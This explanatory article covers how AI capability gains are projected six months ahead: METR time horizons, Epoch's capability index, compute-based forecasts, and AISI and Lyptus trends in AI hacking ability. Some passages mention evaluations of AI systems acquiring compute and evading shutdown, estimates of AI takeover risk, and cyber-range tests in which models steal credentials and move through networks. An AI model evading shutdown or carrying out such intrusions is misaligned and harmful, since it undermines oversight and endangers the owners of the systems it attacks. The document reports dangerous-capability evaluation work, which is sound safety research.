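# Projecting AI capability gains six months ahead: methods, accuracy and uses

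## What is a six-month projection of AI capability, and why that interval?

A six-month projection of AI capability is an estimate of the level a measured ability of AI models will reach in about half a year if its recent trend continues. AI companies, government institutes and independent testers make these projections to judge, before the next models are released, how useful or dangerous they may be. The abilities that get the most attention are breaking into computer systems, changing people's opinions, and doing AI research without human help.

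In November 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI. METR's best estimate of the model's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning that the model completes half of the tasks that take a skilled human that long. METR then projected that the time horizon of OpenAI's models could rise as high as 13 hours 25 minutes over the next six months, by April 2026.

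METR meant that number as a ceiling. It resampled its test data many times, and each resample gave a slightly different growth rate for OpenAI's models and a slightly different starting point for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It also moved the starting point back by 60 days, since OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in-house for that long before release. For every future date, it took the value that only 2.5% of the extended curves exceeded. METR used the ceiling to assess the risk from AI systems that would speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, and from systems able to acquire computing resources, keep them and evade shutdown. It thought that most ways of extending the trend would put the ceiling below 20 hours, and that models at that level would still not be capable enough to pose either danger. It therefore judged the risk from six more months of on-trend development to be low.

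This works only if several assumptions hold. The trend must continue, without an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large jump in computing power, and METR said it could not rule out either. OpenAI must have been truthful in saying that it had shared every tool known to raise the model's performance drastically. METR took that and several other assurances on trust, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff approved the text before publication. The test tasks must also not understate what the model can do in ordinary work. METR had been making forward projections for only about eight months, so it had little track record.

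### Projection, forecast and scenario

A projection states what will happen if a trend continues, and the person making it may privately expect the trend to break. A forecast is what someone actually expects, preferably with a probability attached. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives both for the longest AI time horizon at the end of 2026. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019. Extending that rate gave a projection of somewhat under 20 hours. Cotra suspected that the recent pace was faster, so she forecast a median of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40.

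Some forecasts are conditional, which makes them easy to mistake for projections. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the chance of superintelligence within a year is perhaps one in three if developers do not slow down. Nobody can get that figure by extending a measured curve. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he said of the related risk of an AI takeover that no quantitative model supplies a figure and that any figure is someone's subjective opinion. Checking such an estimate requires examining the forecaster's reasons and past record.

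A scenario is a story about one possible course of events. The best known is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It runs period by period up to the arrival of superhuman AI and is based partly on extrapolated trends. Kokotajlo and colleagues described it as one of many possible futures. In November 2025 they added a note clarifying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

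*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, advises governments to use even long-range AI forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, just as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. (Language models drafted most of the study's text, and researchers directed and checked them.) This is sound advice for contingency planning, but it is less help to a company deciding whether the safeguards on its next model will be enough, because the company needs to know what level of ability to expect and by what date.

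### What has to be measured first

Extending a trend requires a series of measurements on the same scale, and each part of that requirement is harder to meet in AI than it sounds.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given date, whether or not the public can use it. Outside testers mostly see the released ones. During an 11-week investigation of AI research inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, METR learned of three unreleased models whose training had ended between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A public chart drawn that autumn would have left them out. METR's access only partly solved this problem for everyone else, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration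 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

The scale is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which testers score every model. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research, from very short ones to ones that take a human expert a day or more. Human contractors had completed most of them, and METR uses their times to derive a time horizon. Because the tasks stay the same, models from 2023 and 2026 can be plotted on one chart, but the benchmark becomes saturated once the best models solve nearly everything on it. Cotra described METR's as nearly saturated by March 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. These delay saturation, but in METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities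 are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still describe the relevant abilities as getting harder to measure.

A score also depends, sometimes heavily, on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, extra training and computation that testers use to draw out what a model can do. METR measured GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes using its own scaffold, the software that lets a model act step by step on a computer. With OpenAI's Codex scaffold, METR estimated less than an hour for the same model, though on a slightly different set of tasks. Elicitation also includes the token budget, which limits how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may read and write during one attempt. METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, more than in any of its earlier evaluations, and found that those beyond the first 5 million helped only modestly. If the extra tokens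 had helped a great deal, part of the apparent progress since earlier models would have come from the larger token budget.

When models cannot yet do a task, there is no trend to extend. Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI already performs at some minimal level, but a poor one for tasks that it cannot perform. He points to a 2016 table in which the computer scientist Andrew Ng listed what AI could and could not do. The table omits programming, mathematics, image generation and question answering. A forecaster who extrapolated carefully from its entries would have missed most of what people used AI for in 2025.

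Extrapolating even a good benchmark series predicts only a future test score. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that real research work is messier than the benchmarks, and that extrapolated benchmark horizons greatly overstate what models do there. METR had noted the same gap in an evaluation, which mentions agents that solve hour-long coding problems yet make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. METR found this reassuring, because if benchmarks overstate what models can do, a ceiling on benchmark performance is also a ceiling on real ability. Naam concludes that the alarming extrapolations are wrong. Either way, the size of the gap matters as much as the projected score, and the gap could shrink within six months.

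### Where the method comes from

The practice grew out of research on training language models. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI showed that a model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as its developers add parameters, data and computing power. These scaling laws let developers predict that error in advance, but not whether a model could break into a server. In 2021 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, ran a contest in which forecasters predicted benchmark scores for fixed future dates, so that anyone could later compare the predictions with the results. METR's time-horizon trend, published in March 2025, placed six years of models on a single scale. The time horizon doubled about every seven months over the whole period and about every four months in the most recent data.

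### Why six months

METR wanted to cover dangers that can arise before a release, while a developer is still training and using a model internally. Evaluating today's model does little to cover those dangers unless the evaluation also covers the successors that will exist before the next one. A developer normally produces at least one successor within six months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the three training runs that METR learned of at Anthropic ended within about four months. With a one-month projection, there might be no new model to test it against.

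Six months is also close to the period after which some developers' safety frameworks call for a fresh assessment, and to common estimates of how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the frontier. If that lag were exactly six months, a projection of the frontier half a year ahead would also show roughly what anyone could run in a year. Sarma and colleagues add that yearly assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the economy or security in the late 2020s. There is no mathematical reason to choose six months over five or eight.

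Forecasts of human-level AI cover a much longer span, and well-informed people disagree widely about them. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation hosted by Patel (2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Over several years, new training methods, a shortage of chips or AI systems that improve their successors could all change the rate of progress. Fewer such changes have time to occur in six months. The choice of trend also matters less over a short interval. With a doubling time of seven months, the time horizon grows 1.8-fold in half a year; with four months, it grows 2.8-fold. Over three years, the same two assumptions give about 35-fold and 512-fold. A six-month projection can also be checked soon, which is useful in a field where, as Sarma and colleagues complain, few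 forecasts have yet resolved. Surprises are still possible within six months, and Kokotajlo expects superintelligence as early as 2027.

The drawback of a six-month interval is that uncertainty about a model's current capability can exceed all the growth the trend would add in that time. METR's 95% confidence interval for the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 75 to 350 minutes, so the top is 4.7 times the bottom. Six months of growth at the faster rate is smaller than that. For Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra reports an estimate of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and she does not take the 12-hour figure literally.

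Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than those intervals suggest, because much of the error is common to all models. If the benchmark contains tasks that are too hard or broken, every model scores lower. When METR removed seven faulty tasks, the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max rose by 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes, and the estimate for its predecessor, GPT-5, rose by about as much, so the ratio between them hardly changed. Before the removal, though, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's measured gain over GPT-5 was only 25 minutes, from 2 hours 17 minutes to 2 hours 42 minutes. Two results that close can't establish a rate of progress, so a projection needs many models over a longer period.

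### Hacking, persuasion and research

In hacking, a gain means that a model completes longer attacks without human help, which includes finding a way in, moving from one machine to the next and reaching its target. Success is fairly easy to verify, and an attack's length can be given as the number of steps or the time a human specialist would need. This makes hacking the closest of the three to the time-horizon example above.

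A gain in persuasion is a larger change of opinion in people who talk with the model or read what it writes. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article from the research organisation Forethought, uses "persuasion" much more broadly, to cover mass persuasion, relationship-building and deception as well as argument. Linch finds it surprisingly difficult to establish how persuasive AI is now, or was even three months earlier, and thinks researchers understand this ability much less well than AI's ability in hacking or mathematics. This uncertainty makes projection difficult, because a projection has to start from the current level of ability.

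In autonomous research, a gain means that AI systems finish more, or longer, pieces of research without human help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that the company's agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Results varied widely around these averages, with agents succeeding at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs and 25% of the work of writing code for the systems that run finished models. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, a task that calls for judgment, its staff found none of the designs useful.

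## How is a recent rate of progress turned into a projection?

A projection needs a starting level and a growth rate. METR's series of time horizons for software tasks provides both. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR built the series. People and AI models attempt the same tasks, METR uses the results to estimate a time horizon for each model, and a line fitted through the time horizons gives the growth rate.

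### From timed tasks to a time horizon

The 66 shortest of the test's original 170 tasks take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds, and the longest takes about 30 hours. In a task of just under an hour, the solver uses examples to work out the rules for converting data files from one format to another, then writes a script that applies them. In an eight-hour task, the solver speeds up a program for testing share trades by a factor of 30.

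METR recruited professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. It defined a task's human time as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is less affected by one very slow person than the ordinary mean is. METR's researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks that had no human timings.

Each model then attempts each task about eight times. METR counts every attempt as a success or a failure, and for tasks with graded scores, it sets the pass mark at a human level. Many tasks are variants of one another, so METR weights each task by the inverse square root of the number of tasks in its family. Nine variants of a task then count as much as three unrelated tasks.

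Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits this decline with a logistic curve, an S-shape that runs from near-certain success to near-certain failure:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a human, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. METR fits h and β separately for each model so that the curve matches the model's successes and failures as closely as possible. β sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

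The same curve gives the 80% time horizon. With natural logarithms, setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives h × e^(−1.386/β). Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of roughly 0.8 to 1. With a fivefold gap, a model with a 50% horizon of 100 minutes would complete 80% of tasks that take people 20 minutes and, because the curve is symmetrical, 20% of tasks that take them 500 minutes.

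A model can complete some tasks that are longer than its time horizon. For example, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes and completed several tasks of more than four hours.

Because a horizon is stated in human time, its length depends on which people METR timed. On a small set of repairs to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain the code. The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than expected from the maintainers' times.

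METR's formula also treats each human time as exactly known. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis without that assumption. The confidence intervals on the horizons widened by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test whether METR had stronger people on the harder tasks. If so, the human times for long tasks would be too short, the newest models' horizons would be too low, and true growth would be faster than measured.

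Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, questioned the shape of the curve in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They fitted several versions and scored each on data withheld from the fit. A version with the same β for every model did better than METR's original on 11 of 12 measures. They improved the predictions further by dropping the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. In their fit, difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

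This affects how well the recent growth rate predicts future growth. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, had a horizon of about six minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had one of about an hour. Some of the fast growth in that period therefore came from the range where horizons are easier to lengthen, which today's models have long passed. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth has been exponential. They point out that METR fits its curves without using release dates, so the method does not force horizons to rise over time.

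### From time horizons to a growth rate

METR plots each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. In base 2 the line is:

log₂ h = a + b × d

Here d is the release date counted in days, a is the height of the line on day zero, and b is its slope, the number of doublings per day. The doubling time D is 1/b. For models released between 2019 and early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days. They resampled the task families, tasks and attempts 10,000 times and got a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

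If growth continues at that rate, the horizon after x days is today's horizon multiplied by 2^(x/D). Half a year is 182.6 days, so the six-month growth factor G is:

G = 2^(182.6/D)

In January 2026 METR remeasured 14 models on an enlarged suite of 228 tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives three doubling times, each from a fit that starts at a different date. The last column of the table applies each one to the 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model at the time.

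| Models in the fit | Doubling time D (days) | Doublings in six months | Growth factor G | 320 minutes becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 | 0.93 | 1.9 | 10 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 | 1.40 | 2.6 | 14 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 | 2.06 | 4.2 | 22 hours |

The slowest and fastest projections differ by a factor of 2.2 only because their fits start in different years. The long window has the most data, but it reaches back to GPT-2, which had a horizon of two seconds. Its values for models from before 2023 also come from the earlier version of the test, because METR did not remeasure those models. The short window is closest to present conditions but contains few models. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in a trend for 2024–2025 alone because it rested on seven frontier models. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which puts G between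 2.2 and 3.3. METR gives no interval for the doubling time since 2024.

Changing the tasks also changes the rate. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which would have made G 3.2 instead of 4.2. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, so the line through them became steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it has no rigid rule for choosing tasks. It had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, so the timings are weakest for the longest tasks.

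Kwa and colleagues found a still faster rate on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in public software. The doubling time was around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They attribute the gap partly to SWE-bench Verified's figures for how long each task takes a human. These are annotators' estimates and are too low for the easiest tasks, which makes older models look worse than they were and growth look faster.

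A test of whether tidy benchmark tasks make progress look faster than it is gave more reassuring results. Kwa and colleagues scored METR's longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or a limited resource. Models did worse on the messier tasks than on others of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. All of this evidence concerns software and research work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the method to other domains, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, though often with less robust data.

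### Claude Opus 4.5, six months on

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, so the table's last column gives projections for late May 2026 of about 10, 14 or 22 hours. These projections don't include the uncertainty in the starting point, since METR's interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. Applying the middle growth rate to the ends of that interval gives 7.5 and 32 hours, a wider range than the choice of window produces.

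By late May, METR's highest measured horizon was at least 16 hours (interval 8.5 to 55 hours), for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. All three projections lie inside that interval, so the result doesn't show which rate was right.

A stricter comparison uses the date of the model. A chart by Dror Poleg, drawn from METR's results file, dates the latest frontier measurement to April 2026, about four and a half months after Opus 4.5. For early April, the three rates give roughly 9, 11 and 15 hours. The measurement of "at least 16" hours is above all three, which somewhat favours the fastest rate, but the slowest rate's projection is still just within the interval.

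The 16-hour figure is a lower bound, because METR does not trust its January suite to measure longer horizons. METR also corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March 2026. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the correction lowered the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12.0. The starting point and the outcome therefore come from different versions of the method. The correction barely changed the growth rates. Poleg's chart gives corrected doubling times of about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023.

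### Capability indices

METR's method needs tasks whose human completion times are known. A capability index doesn't need those times, so it can use ordinary benchmarks, even when no single benchmark covers all the models. For example, a 2023 model might have scores on an easy benchmark and a medium one, and a 2026 model might have scores on the medium one and a hard one. The medium benchmark links the two models, and a long enough chain of such links puts every model and benchmark on one scale.

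Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built an index of this kind at the research organisation Epoch AI, together with researchers from Google DeepMind. Their model of a benchmark score is another logistic curve:

score = σ(k × (C − B))

C is the AI model's capability and B is the benchmark's difficulty. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope k is how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and it is low when the benchmark's questions vary a lot in difficulty. Ho and colleagues took 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, after leaving out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They then looked for the values of C, B and k that best fit all the scores together.

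Such a scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same amount to every C and every B leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by assigning WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

The best models' capability rose roughly linearly, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). The fit used no dates, so it did not assume this linear trend. To extend the trend, a forecaster adds the same amount for each month, which comes to 0.275 units over half a year. A time-horizon projection instead multiplies by a fixed factor each month.

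The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same method to data that Epoch AI keeps updating, but uses a scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. On the original scale, those two models are 0.84 units apart, using the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The trend of 0.55 units a year is therefore about 13 ECI points a year, and a six-month projection adds six or seven points to the best current score. The conversion is approximate because each new batch of scores shifts the older estimates a little.

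Six points can be translated into benchmark scores and time horizons. On a benchmark where a model scores 50%, a gain of 0.275 units raises the score to 57% if the slope is 1, and to 75% if the slope is 4. Ho and colleagues also matched their scale to METR's time horizons. The match was fairly close, with capability accounting for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. By their formula, a year's gain of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by 7.6, so half a year multiplies it by about 2.8. That is near METR's six-month factor of 2.6 for the period since 2023, which gives the estimate some support, though the two series share many models.

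The main weakness is the assumption that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues call false but accept for simplicity. Claude models do better than their index value predicts on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a benchmark that involves images, while Google's Gemini models show roughly the reverse. If developers put most of their effort into hacking or research ability, those abilities could improve substantially with little effect on the index. The difficulty estimates for the hardest benchmarks are also unreliable because few models have scored well on them yet. Ho and colleagues think these estimates are probably too high.

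### Which curve predicts best?

A straight line is one of several ways to extend a series, and the curve that best fits past data may predict badly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight candidate curves by their errors on data not used to fit them.

Epoch AI applied all eight to four measures of capability. The first was the ECI. The second was the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, which follows a straight line when the horizon's doubling time is constant. The third was an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks. The fourth came from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

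The simplest candidate was one straight line. Another had two lines, one for reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and one for all other models. A third was a straight line that could change slope once, at a date chosen from the data. The other five curved upwards, some gently and some sharply. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date.

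To imitate real forecasting, Epoch AI first fitted every curve to METR's data up to January 2024 and measured how far each one missed the later results. It then added one more observation to the fit and repeated the procedure until the data ran out. For the other measures, the first cut-off was between June 2024 and January 2025. Epoch AI calculated errors over several intervals but chose six months ahead as its main test, a compromise between forecasting a useful distance ahead and having enough data left to check. It measured error as root mean square error, which gives disproportionate weight to large misses.

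A burst of model releases can look like faster progress, so Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways. One used only models that set a record, another used the main numbered releases of the three largest developers, and two tracked the best available score day by day. All four led to the same broad conclusions.

Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, and the pair of lines predicted best across those three. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump in capability and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers have not trained their models for such restricted conditions. It also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change confidently.

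For a six-month projection, it makes sense to give the most weight to models of the current type. METR's window since 2024 is therefore a better basis than its window since 2019, which averages two different periods. The 88.6-day estimate is still uncertain, because several of the upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well as the pair of lines, and Epoch AI says it cannot pin down a precise growth rate.

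The test also gave the winner an advantage it would not have had in real forecasting. Epoch AI drew up its candidates in 2026, when it already knew that reasoning models had arrived. In the summer of 2024, nobody outside the companies could have drawn a separate trend line for them. The procedure produced many error figures, but they overlap a great deal because the period from January 2024 to April 2026 contains only four separate six-month periods. The three measures that showed a speed-up all lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train on the results, so forecasters can't simply use the same growth rate for persuasion.

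### Projecting from training compute

All of these methods extend the trend in capability over time. Another approach projects training compute, the computing power developers use to train a model, and estimates capability from that. The forecaster plots benchmark scores against the logarithm of training compute, fits an S-shaped curve, estimates how much compute the next models will use, and reads their predicted scores off the curve. An advantage of this approach is that forecasters can see part of the future compute in advance, because developers must order chips and build data centres long before a training run.

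David Owen took this approach to benchmark scores in 2024. So did Govind Pimpale and colleagues at Apollo Research, who first project a general capability score and then derive the benchmark result from it. While models still score close to zero, the data contain little sign of where the steep part of the curve will begin. Owen's work revealed this limit, and Ho and colleagues ran into it with their hardest benchmarks.

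The forecaster also needs a growth rate for compute, which has not been constant either. Kwa and colleagues cite an OpenAI analysis in which the compute of the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. The online essay *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, gives a more recent estimate, that compute grows by a factor of three to four a year, and notes that time horizons had historically grown at about the same rate. If both kept growing at that rate, the horizon would increase by a factor of 1.7 to 2 in half a year, from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to 9 to 11 hours by late May 2026.

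By the essay's estimate, time horizons grew about tenfold a year in 2024 and 2025, or 3.2-fold in six months, although the cost of compute grew no faster than before. The essay attributes much of this to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers had found a more productive use for compute, and a projection based on the total amount of compute would have missed the gain. Something similar may have happened again at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on the company's own capability index was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and that METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the reason.

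Compute is more useful as a warning of a slowdown, because a shortage of chips or money would affect the supply of compute before it affected benchmark results. Kwa and colleagues name compute as the factor that could slow the time-horizon trend, though better algorithms could make up part of the loss.

### Adjusting a trend by judgement

The data don't settle which period to measure the rate over or whether that rate will last, so forecasters rely on judgement. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, an essay by someone who works on METR's metric, draws two lines through the same measurements. With a doubling time of four months, AI systems would be able to do a working month of software engineering (167 hours) by the end of 2027, and with seven months, by the end of 2029. The essay predicts that future models will follow the faster line more closely.

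*METR Time Horizons* starts from similar figures but reaches the opposite conclusion. It attributes the fast growth to the scaling up of reinforcement learning, which a developer could multiply many times over at little cost while it took up a small share of compute, but which can grow only as fast as total compute once that share is large. The essay therefore projects that doubling times will return to about seven months during 2026 or 2027, though it allows that progress could speed up instead if AI systems start to make AI research much faster.

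The disagreement depends on how much room reinforcement learning had left, which outsiders cannot see directly. METR's measurements from early 2026 show no slowdown at the 50% success rate. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, even the fastest rate in the table projected a horizon of less than ten hours, but METR's corrected estimate was 12. However, readers who commented on the essay pointed out that the 80% horizons had risen quickly up to o3 and then more slowly, and that Opus 4.6 lay on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2. Kwa and colleagues had found almost the same doubling time for both success rates, 207 and 204 days, so a lasting difference in growth would be new. The apparent difference could also mean that noise had inflated the latest 50% estimates.

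Forecasters who adjust a trend can make the adjustment easy to check by also publishing the unadjusted figure, as Cotra did with her 24-hour median for the end of 2026. Her adjustment was small compared with the gap between projections based on different periods. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, METR's rate since 2023 gives about 45 hours by the end of 2026, and its rate since 2024 gives more than 120. Both are above 40 hours, which Cotra gave only a one-in-five chance of being exceeded. METR published those faster rates at the end of January, the month she made her forecast. Soon afterwards, it measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6, already half her median for December.

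## How fast is AI hacking improving, and have projections of it held?

So far, the projections of AI hacking ability that anyone can check have been too low. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, estimated one growth rate in November 2025 and a much faster one in February 2026. By May, two new models had exceeded both trends. How far the projections fell short is uncertain, because the best models now solve nearly all of AISI's longest timed tasks and scores depend heavily on the token budget.

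### Isolated challenges and cyber ranges

Most of the data on hacking come from capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. AISI has 95 isolated tasks at four difficulty levels, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The tasks cover skills such as attacking websites and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code.

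AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It calculates a time horizon from these times and the models' success rates, much as METR does for software, but focuses on 80% success. For example, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025.

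A capture-the-flag challenge tests a few skills in isolation, whereas a real attack takes many steps across many machines. Testers imitate such an attack with a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to get through. AISI has two. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes "The Last Ones", a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts without passwords and has to steal credentials, move between machines and reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps. The other range, "Cooling Tower", is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI reports how many attempts reach the end and how many steps the average attempt completes, but it doesn't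 calculate time horizons from only two ranges.

### The AI Security Institute's trend lines

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it put the doubling time since late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, at 4.7 months. This raised the projected six-month gain from 1.7-fold to 2.4-fold. If the November estimate also used earlier data, part of the difference comes from the choice of period, as it does with METR's rates.

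The February estimate looked fairly robust. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, which means growth of 2.3 to 2.8 times in six months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software tasks over the same period, again at 80% success.

A rough projection from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes gives 27 minutes six months later, at the end of March 2026, using the November rate, or 39 minutes using the February rate. AISI then tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Six tasks in AISI's set take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt. The models failed so rarely on the longest tasks that AISI could not put a useful upper limit on either model's horizon. AISI said the two models had substantially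 exceeded both trends, but that it was unclear whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from the summer of 2026, puts the frontier's horizon at roughly two hours under the same token budget. Starting from Sonnet 4.5, the November rate would have given about 35 minutes by the end of June, nine months later, and the February rate about 60 minutes. The frontier's horizon was therefore about twice what the February rate implied and more than three times what the November rate implied. These multiples depend on a single model as the starting point, and they may be too low because Mythos Preview is not among the models that The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* names in the comparison. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly.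 Those failures pull the fitted curve down, which helps explain why the horizon is only two hours for models that solve eight-hour tasks. AISI had posted no newer estimate of the doubling time by late October 2026.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into an index, using a modified version of the method behind Epoch AI's general capability index, and compares new models with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). If the estimate for Mythos Preview is right, a six-month projection along that trend would have missed more progress than it predicted. The hacking index includes AISI's challenges and ranges, so it only partly confirms AISI's finding. The index mostly measures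 the ability to exploit a weakness that someone has already found.

Some of the surprise came from improvement between versions of the same model. Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, and a much stronger one by April. AISI also recorded better results from a newer version of the model than from the one it first tested. A trend line with one date and one score per model can't show these improvements.

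### Lyptus Research's estimate

Lyptus Research, a nonprofit AI safety group in Australia, applied METR's method to hacking independently of AISI. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the study used 291 tasks and involved ten professional security experts. Lyptus found that the 50% time horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. At those rates, the horizon grows by a factor of 1.5 or 2.1 in six months. The study's best models, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, both from February 2026, had horizons of about three hours with a two-million-token budget.

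Lyptus's rate since 2024 is slower than AISI's 4.7 months, though the two groups used different tasks, success rates and token budgets. For both groups, the newest models did better than the fitted trend. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted in his newsletter, *Import AI 452*, that GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6 lay above both of Lyptus's lines.

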